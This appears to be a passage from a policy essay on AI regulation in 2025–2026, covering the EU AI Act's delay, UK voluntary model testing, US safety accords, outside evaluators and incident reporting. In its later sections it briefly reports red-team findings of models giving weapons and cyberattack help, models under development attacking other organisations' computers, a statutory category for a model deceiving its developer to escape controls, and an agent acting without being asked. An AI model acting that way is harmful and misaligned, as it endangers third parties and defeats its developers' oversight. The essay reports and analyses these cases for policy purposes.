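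This objection applies more to some of Olson's demands than to others. A duty to test a model and share the results can remain useful as the technology changes, because regulators can update the tests without changing the duty. A capability threshold written into a statute would probably be out of date within a year or two.

### The companies' request and Olson's "smart pause"

On 3 July 2025, five months after the Paris summit, 46 executives of European companies, including Airbus and the French developer Mistral, signed an open letter asking the Commission to delay parts of the AI Act. The law firm Pinsent Masons quoted their request for a two-year "clock-stop" on the duties for general-purpose models, due in August 2025, and those for high-risk systems, due in August 2026. The executives complained that guidelines and standards were unfinished and that the code of practice had not come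 out. They wanted time for companies to prepare and for the EU to simplify the rules.

Olson (2025) responded on 8 July in a Bloomberg Opinion column, *Europe's AI Law Needs a Smart Pause, Not a Stop*. She compared the letter with the 2023 call for a six-month pause in AI development, which Elon Musk had backed, and wrote that executives were now pointing "the 'pause' gun" at the EU. She called the proposal blunt and said it missed the nuance of the problem. More than 45 companies claimed that a blanket pause would help Europe catch up with the United States and China, but Olson wrote that it would not.

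Olson had a good case that a delay would not help European AI developers catch up. The duties for general-purpose models apply to every company that offers one in the EU, so suspending them would have relieved OpenAI and Google as much as Mistral. It would not have given European developers more chips or capital. A delay would be more useful to a company like Airbus, which uses AI in its products and would otherwise have to prepare for rules before their technical details existed.

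In her opening paragraphs, Olson rejects a blanket pause but does not say which duties a "smart" one would cover. One possibility, based on the letter's two complaints, is to postpone only the duties for high-risk systems. The code of practice appeared on 10 July, a week after the letter, which removed the main argument for postponing the duties for general-purpose models, but the standards for high-risk systems were still missing.

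On the day the code came out, Caroli and Uuk (2025) opposed the request in *EU Rules for General-Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready*. They attributed the code's lateness partly to criticism from American technology companies and the Trump administration. If so, industry pressure had helped create the uncertainty that other companies now gave as a reason for delay.

### From refusal to reversal

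The Commission at first refused to delay the law. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said in July 2025: "There is no grace period. There is no pause." The law firm King & Spalding (2025) also reported that the Commission had ruled out a pause. The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August as planned, but developers still had a grace period in practice, because the law gave the Commission no power to fine them until a year later.

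On 19 November 2025, the Commission changed course and proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation to postpone the duties for high-risk systems. Anticoruptie.md's *The Wrong Pause* (2025) quoted Regnier's words as the Commission was drafting its plan, and called the change a reversal of a democratic commitment that put companies' timelines before public safety. The Regulatory Review reported that political commentators believed the Trump administration had influenced the change. American pressure was public and the timing fits, but neither shows how much that pressure affected the decision, since the Commission also had a practical problem with the standards.

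The Commission proposed a start date that depended on when standards and other guidance were ready, with a final deadline in case they never were. The Parliament and the Council replaced this with fixed dates, as A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains. Fixed dates are easier to plan for, and they give nobody a reason to slow the standards down. Companies get the full delay even if the standards are ready early, but they must still comply on time if the standards are late.

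According to the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* (2026), negotiators reached a provisional agreement on 7 May 2026, which the Parliament approved on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. The omnibus entered into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk duties would have begun to apply.

### What the EU delayed and what it did not

The delay covers high-risk systems used in sensitive areas and AI that serves as a safety component in products the EU already regulates, such as medical devices. The date for systems used in sensitive areas moved back sixteen months, while the date for AI in regulated products moved back twelve, from August 2027 to August 2028.

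| Duty | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems in sensitive areas | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for new systems | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
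| The same marks, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |

Other transparency duties were not delayed either, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*. The new marks are meant to help people detect synthetic images, audio, video and text. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* reports that more than 180 organisations had signed a code of practice on them. The EU's existing bans on certain uses of AI stayed in force, and the Omnibus added a ban, effective 2 December 2026, on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent.

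The delay may permanently exempt some systems. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. One unit sold before that date covers every later unit of the same model. A company could start selling a recruitment tool in November 2027 and keep selling it unchanged for years without meeting the new requirements. The original law had the same exemption, but the Omnibus gives companies sixteen more months to qualify for it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

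The Omnibus also strengthened enforcement. It put the AI Office in charge of most AI systems whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model, which would include ChatGPT. For those systems, the Office can inspect company premises, order access to a system and appoint independent auditors. A company that resists can face daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover. Olson wanted audits too, but she wanted a capability threshold to trigger them automatically, whereas the Office decides when to use its powers.

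### The case for delay and the case against it

The main argument for the delay is that the harmonised standards were late. These technical documents translate general legal duties into specific steps. For example, the law requires a high-risk system to be accurate and robust, and a standard describes how to test that. A company that follows the standard can presume that it complies with the law, while one without a standard has to prove compliance point by point. Europe's standards bodies were supposed to deliver the documents in April 2025. According to World Commerce Review's *Europe's regulatory double bind* (2026), the EU had formally recognised none of them by June 2026. The Omnibus also cites the late appointment of the national authorities needed to enforce many of the duties.

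The seatbelt comparison works least well for the EU law on this point. American regulators required a device that manufacturers already knew how to fit. The EU set a date for its high-risk duties before anyone had written the instructions for meeting them, so some delay was reasonable. While the EU was still considering a pause, CEPA's *The Washington Effect* argued for one because extra time would let the AI Office hire inspectors and member states set up their authorities. CEPA added that a delay would be credible only if it required visible progress on these tasks. The Omnibus meets this condition only in part. It sets a deadline of August 2027 for some of the Commission's guidelines, but its preamble merely urges the Commission to have other support ready "in due time" and to give the AI Office enough staff.

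The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argued in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) that the law's main problems lie in its design, and that the Omnibus "gives everyone more time to remain uncertain". One set of standards is supposed to serve fields as different as healthcare, policing and education, but a standard that works in one field may be almost meaningless in another. Too few organisations are qualified to assess products that fall under several EU laws at once. The Omnibus lets a single body carry out a combined assessment, but this achieves little if few bodies have the expertise. She also criticised the threshold of 10^25 operations, arguing that only a few leading developers can tell with confidence whether a model crosses it.

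Raposo thinks the law demands too much of high-risk systems and that its complexity favours companies with enough lawyers and money to cope. Her argument is strongest on the standards' scope, which more time will not change. It is weaker on unfinished documents and scarce assessors, where the extra sixteen months could help if the EU uses them. The objection to the computing threshold matters least here, because it concerns general-purpose models, and the Omnibus did not postpone the duties for those. The rule is also aimed at the few developers who can afford that much computing.

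## Voluntary testing against binding rules, late 2025 to 2026

Olson spoke to Rishi Sunak at Bloomberg's New Economy Forum in November 2025, the same month the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties. Sunak had organised the Bletchley Park summit and once said that Britain should be the "home of AI safety regulation". He now told her that "the right thing to do here is not to regulate", because companies such as OpenAI were "working really well" with the security researchers in London who tested their models. Olson published the exchange on 3 December in *ChatGPT Has Been Handed the Right to Self-Rule*.

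The companies had volunteered for these tests, and Olson told Sunak that they might change their minds. He replied, "So far we haven't reached that point, which is positive," according to the version the Indian newspaper Mint printed as *Soft-pedalling AI regulation is like playing with fire* (2025). Olson asked what would happen when the companies did change their minds. She considered his reversal part of a wider shift among governments, which hoped AI would revive stagnant economies and saw no need for strict rules without clear evidence of widespread harm.

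Sunak's U-turn was smaller than Olson suggested. A week before the Bletchley summit, he had already said in a speech that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate", and his government never introduced an AI bill. He also had a new interest in the matter by the time he spoke to Olson, having become an adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic in October 2025, though he said he would give the fees to charity.

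Sunak described the record so far but did not answer her question. A company has little reason to refuse a quick test that makes its product look trustworthy, but it has more reason when a rival is about to release a similar model or when the testers may find a fault that is expensive to fix. He could have answered that Parliament can legislate after the first refusal, but a bill takes months, and the company could release its model in the meantime.

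### Counting the safety staff

In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, published on 18 March 2026, Olson examined how much AI companies spend on safety when no law sets a minimum. She wrote that the people working on AI safety "might fit on a single transatlantic flight", though she called her count a "rough estimate". She also said that investment in safety roles seemed negligible compared with the money going into more powerful systems.

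*Safety's rounding error*, published on the anonymous website Mentat, attributes to the column a count of roughly 373 full-time safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. The four companies employed more than 11,000 people, so safety staff made up about 3.4% of the total. Mentat notes that the counting method is undisclosed. It also cites reported team sizes of about 200 at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. If those figures belong to the same count, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had about 170 safety staff between them.

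The percentage also depends on how fast the companies hire for other teams. Evans (2026) cited a Financial Times report that OpenAI planned to grow from 4,500 employees to 8,000 by the end of the year. The table shows how the percentage would change if none of the new employees joined the safety teams.

| Calculation | Safety staff | All staff | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four companies, March 2026 | 373 | 11,000 | 3.4% |
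| Four companies, after OpenAI's planned growth | 373 | 14,500 | 2.6% |
| OpenAI alone, March 2026 | 200 | 4,500 | 4.4% |
| OpenAI alone, after its planned growth | 200 | 8,000 | 2.5% |

Mentat took the plan as evidence that OpenAI was hiring to make its models more capable. Evans says the plan covered every function, so the safety teams may grow too, and OpenAI would need about 356 safety staff to keep them at 4.4% of its workforce. Many of the new employees will work in sales. The research group Epoch AI found that over a year sales and related jobs rose from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's vacancies, and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's. Hiring salespeople lowers the percentage of staff who work on safety without moving anyone off safety work, so comparing safety staff with research staff alone would test Olson's complaint better.

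The definition of "safety" matters at least as much. Alignment researchers try to make a model pursue the goals its developer intends, red-teamers attack it to find weaknesses, and trust-and-safety staff deal with abusive users. Lindsay, in *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future*, grouped AI safety with trust and safety and security engineering, but counted alignment and interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) as research. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counted technical and non-technical safety staff separately, and put the technical staff at 604 full-time posts across the field, including nonprofits. Compared with that technical figure, Olson's 373 at four companies could be reasonable or much too high, depending on whom she included.

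Her broad point holds despite most of this, because doubling the count would still give less than 7%. The comparison with money is weaker, because a headcount leaves out, on both sides, the large sums developers spend on chips and data centres. It doesn't show how much computing power the safety researchers get or whether they can delay a release. A small team with that authority may matter more than a much larger one that writes reports.

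Other measures rank the companies differently. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* found that OpenAI's published research was better than its reputation suggested, although the differences between companies were close to the margin of error. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* put OpenAI first for risk assessment, citing its broad set of tests and its work with outside testers. xAI fell from fourth to seventh overall and received a failing grade, which is consistent with reports that it has only a handful of safety staff.

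Mistral, the leading European developer, scored lowest, even though the EU has the strictest law. This does not fit the expectation that binding rules produce safer companies, but the index came out in July 2026, just before the Commission gained its power to fine developers.

### What the AI Security Institute can do

In *‘Dangerous’ Mythos Is Showcasing London’s AI Skills*, published on 7 May 2026, Olson wrote that government oversight was the one thing AI was missing, and that Britain was better placed than the United States to provide it. The title refers to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that is exceptionally good at breaking into computer systems, and to the skills of the AI Security Institute, the government body that Sunak had praised to her.

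The institute's staff try to make models do things their developers trained them to refuse, and measure what the models can do without human help. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that the institute had about 100 employees, from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, and had found major safety gaps in every leading model it tested. Its testers got AI systems to give instructions for chemical and biological weapons, and to plan and carry out cyberattacks. The institute publishes its research, so outsiders can learn from tests they could not run themselves.

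Anthropic gave the institute access to Mythos. According to tomsmilton's *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, no other government body outside the United States received it for safety testing. The institute later wrote that in April Mythos became the first model to beat its small, weakly defended simulated company network. Mowshowitz's *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance* quotes the Anthropic executive Logan Graham, who cited the institute and the security firm XBOW as independent confirmation that Mythos was a "step change".

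Graham's remark helps explain why companies cooperate. A government laboratory's finding is more credible than a developer's own announcement, so it can help a company persuade customers and officials to take its model seriously. Companies have less incentive to cooperate when the finding is unwelcome.

The institute has no legal power to demand a model, fine a company that refuses to provide one, or stop a release after a bad result. Olson's praise is consistent with her objection to voluntary testing if she meant that Britain has the most capable testers. It is inconsistent if she meant that their present work amounts to government oversight, because Sunak had defended the same arrangement to her six months earlier, and she had called it self-rule.

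Parliament could resolve the tension by requiring companies to let the institute test any advanced model before they offer it in Britain. The Labour Party's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation of the few companies developing the most powerful models, but the institute still relies on companies agreeing to the tests. Given the size of Britain's market, a developer might respond to a legal requirement by releasing its model elsewhere first.

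Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) argues that countries will govern frontier AI through institutions with technical credibility, which supports Olson's confidence in the institute. In an article for CEPA, Granados Hernández found that the institute was respected in Washington and Brussels and that its American partnership drew on the Five Eyes intelligence network. One person she quoted doubted that any single evaluator could set global standards.

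The institute can test Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, without anyone's permission because its weights are downloadable. But unless Moonshot offers the model earlier, the institute can test it only after release, when nobody can withdraw the copies.

### The change of policy in Washington

The Trump administration began 2025 opposed to most of this. At the Paris summit, Vance said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, and he suggested that companies asking for regulation might want to crush future competitors. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* described how Mythos made officials reconsider. Pethokoukis (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, wrote that the model alarmed Vance so much that he summoned the heads of the AI companies. Vance wanted to know how small-town banks, hospitals and water utilities could defend themselves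 against it.

By early May 2026, Microsoft, Alphabet and xAI had agreed to give American officials early access to new models for national security testing. The administration was also weighing formal oversight, including mandatory approval before release, as the Food and Drug Administration requires for medicines. Olson noted the agreements but still preferred Britain. She had a case on technical experience, but the United States has the stronger legal position because Congress could compel developers based there to cooperate wherever they sell their products. At the time, both governments relied on the companies' consent.

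Washington did not follow its testing agreements with a statute. In September, *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (Noah, 2026) criticised Trump for saying that no regulation was needed, and warned against letting Anthropic and OpenAI design it. On 29 September Trump met the heads of AI companies, who signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments.

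The accord gained deadlines in December. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors a month before the standards are due. Unless those standards specify staffing, a company could also meet the safety-team commitment with a very small team, which was Olson's complaint in March.

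These commitments are more specific than the Bletchley statement on testing, with definite actions and dates, but they are still voluntary. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) compared federal policy to software that engineers keep patching instead of rebuilding. They argued that the government was relying on laws written for other industries and purposes, and that Congress should create a new expert agency.

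### Outside evaluators and redaction

Anthropic and OpenAI had each brought in outside evaluators before the December deadlines. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff members from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

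OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) named four evaluators: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the evaluators to delay publication.

This is closer to what Olson wanted than the self-audits she had expected in 2023. An evaluator inside the company can read internal discussions and see problems that would never appear in a test of the finished model. Anthropic likened the METR staff to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. The access is similar, but METR's staff lack an examiner's authority. They are inside Anthropic because the company agreed to it, while a bank examiner works for a public body and the bank can't end the arrangement.

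Some redaction is reasonable, since a report on a security weakness could help an attacker. But a reader can't tell whether a blacked-out paragraph contained a trade secret or an embarrassing finding. A law could require that the full report go to a regulator and the redacted one to the public, so that neither company's redactions would limit what the government knew.

### Reporting incidents

In 2025 Olson demanded tests before release, but events in 2026 exposed a danger that such tests don't remove. In *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, MacCarthy and Beier (2026) described experiments over the summer in which models that companies were still developing or testing attacked other organisations' computers. They cited a report that companies were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. The harm came from the companies' own tests, so requiring more tests would not have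 prevented it. MacCarthy and Beier wanted legal safeguards on how companies conduct research and testing.

Governments also need to hear about such incidents. The EU AI Act requires companies to report them for models with systemic risk, and OpenAI reported a security incident to the AI Office in 2026. The EU's code of practice asks for a first report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach. The scope of the Act's reporting duty is less certain for incidents during development, because the Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market.

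American state duties are weaker. California's SB 53, the 2025 law that also requires summaries of catastrophic risk assessments, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent. The law defines these incidents narrowly. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over the model counts if it leads to death or injury. Other harm counts if it results from a catastrophic risk, which the law ties to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer to escape controls also counts if this materially raises the catastrophic risk. A model that broke into another company's network without hurting anyone could fall outside this definition.

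Anthropic's proposed federal bill uses a similar threshold. According to Politico's account, quoted by Merchant (2026) in *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future*, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Merchant called the bill "a bad joke". That is too dismissive, because the bill would give American officials a power to block releases that they lack under the White House accord. The European Commission already has a comparable power to make a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. But under Anthropic's bill officials would have to show that a disaster was imminent before they could act, and they could hardly do that without a right to test the model first.

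Most of the failures Olson writes about are much smaller. On 12 November 2026, in *AI agents are a solution looking for a problem*, she described a user of Meta's agent Muse who received a message about an email he had never asked it to find. Meta blamed a bug. Olson was writing about weak demand for agents and proposed no regulation there. Incident laws aimed at catastrophes don't cover errors like this, so they would do little about the everyday unreliability she cited in March as a reason for alarm.

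### The case for voluntary access

Supporters of voluntary testing can point to what the AI Security Institute achieved without a statute. It recruited people from the companies it tests, including a research director from Google DeepMind who wrote on leaving, in *Reflections on AISI*, that the institute had greatly sharpened the discussion of AI risks within governments. A cooperative developer can also explain how its model works and fix a fault while the testers are still there, whereas a company facing a legal penalty might send lawyers and hand over the minimum. This is a good argument for keeping the relationship technical, but not a decisive one against a law, because bank examiners combine daily cooperation with legal powers.

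Delay is a more serious drawback. Willison (2026) quoted Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, who argued in June that developers earn back their investment in the few months before competitors catch up. Every week of waiting for approval shortens that period. This is an argument against a slow licensing system, though a law could address it by setting a fixed deadline for the testers. It also undermines Sunak's confidence, because if a week's delay is so expensive, a company under pressure has a strong reason to stop volunteering.

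Licensing may also protect the largest companies from small competitors, as Vance suspected. Requiring tests only for the most capable models would avoid much of this, since few small companies can afford to train one. Noah's warning about letting Anthropic and OpenAI design the rules still applies to how legislators decide which models to include.

Any such duty would also need staff to carry it out. The EU's AI Office can compel companies to cooperate, but its evaluation unit is much smaller than the British institute, which cannot compel them.
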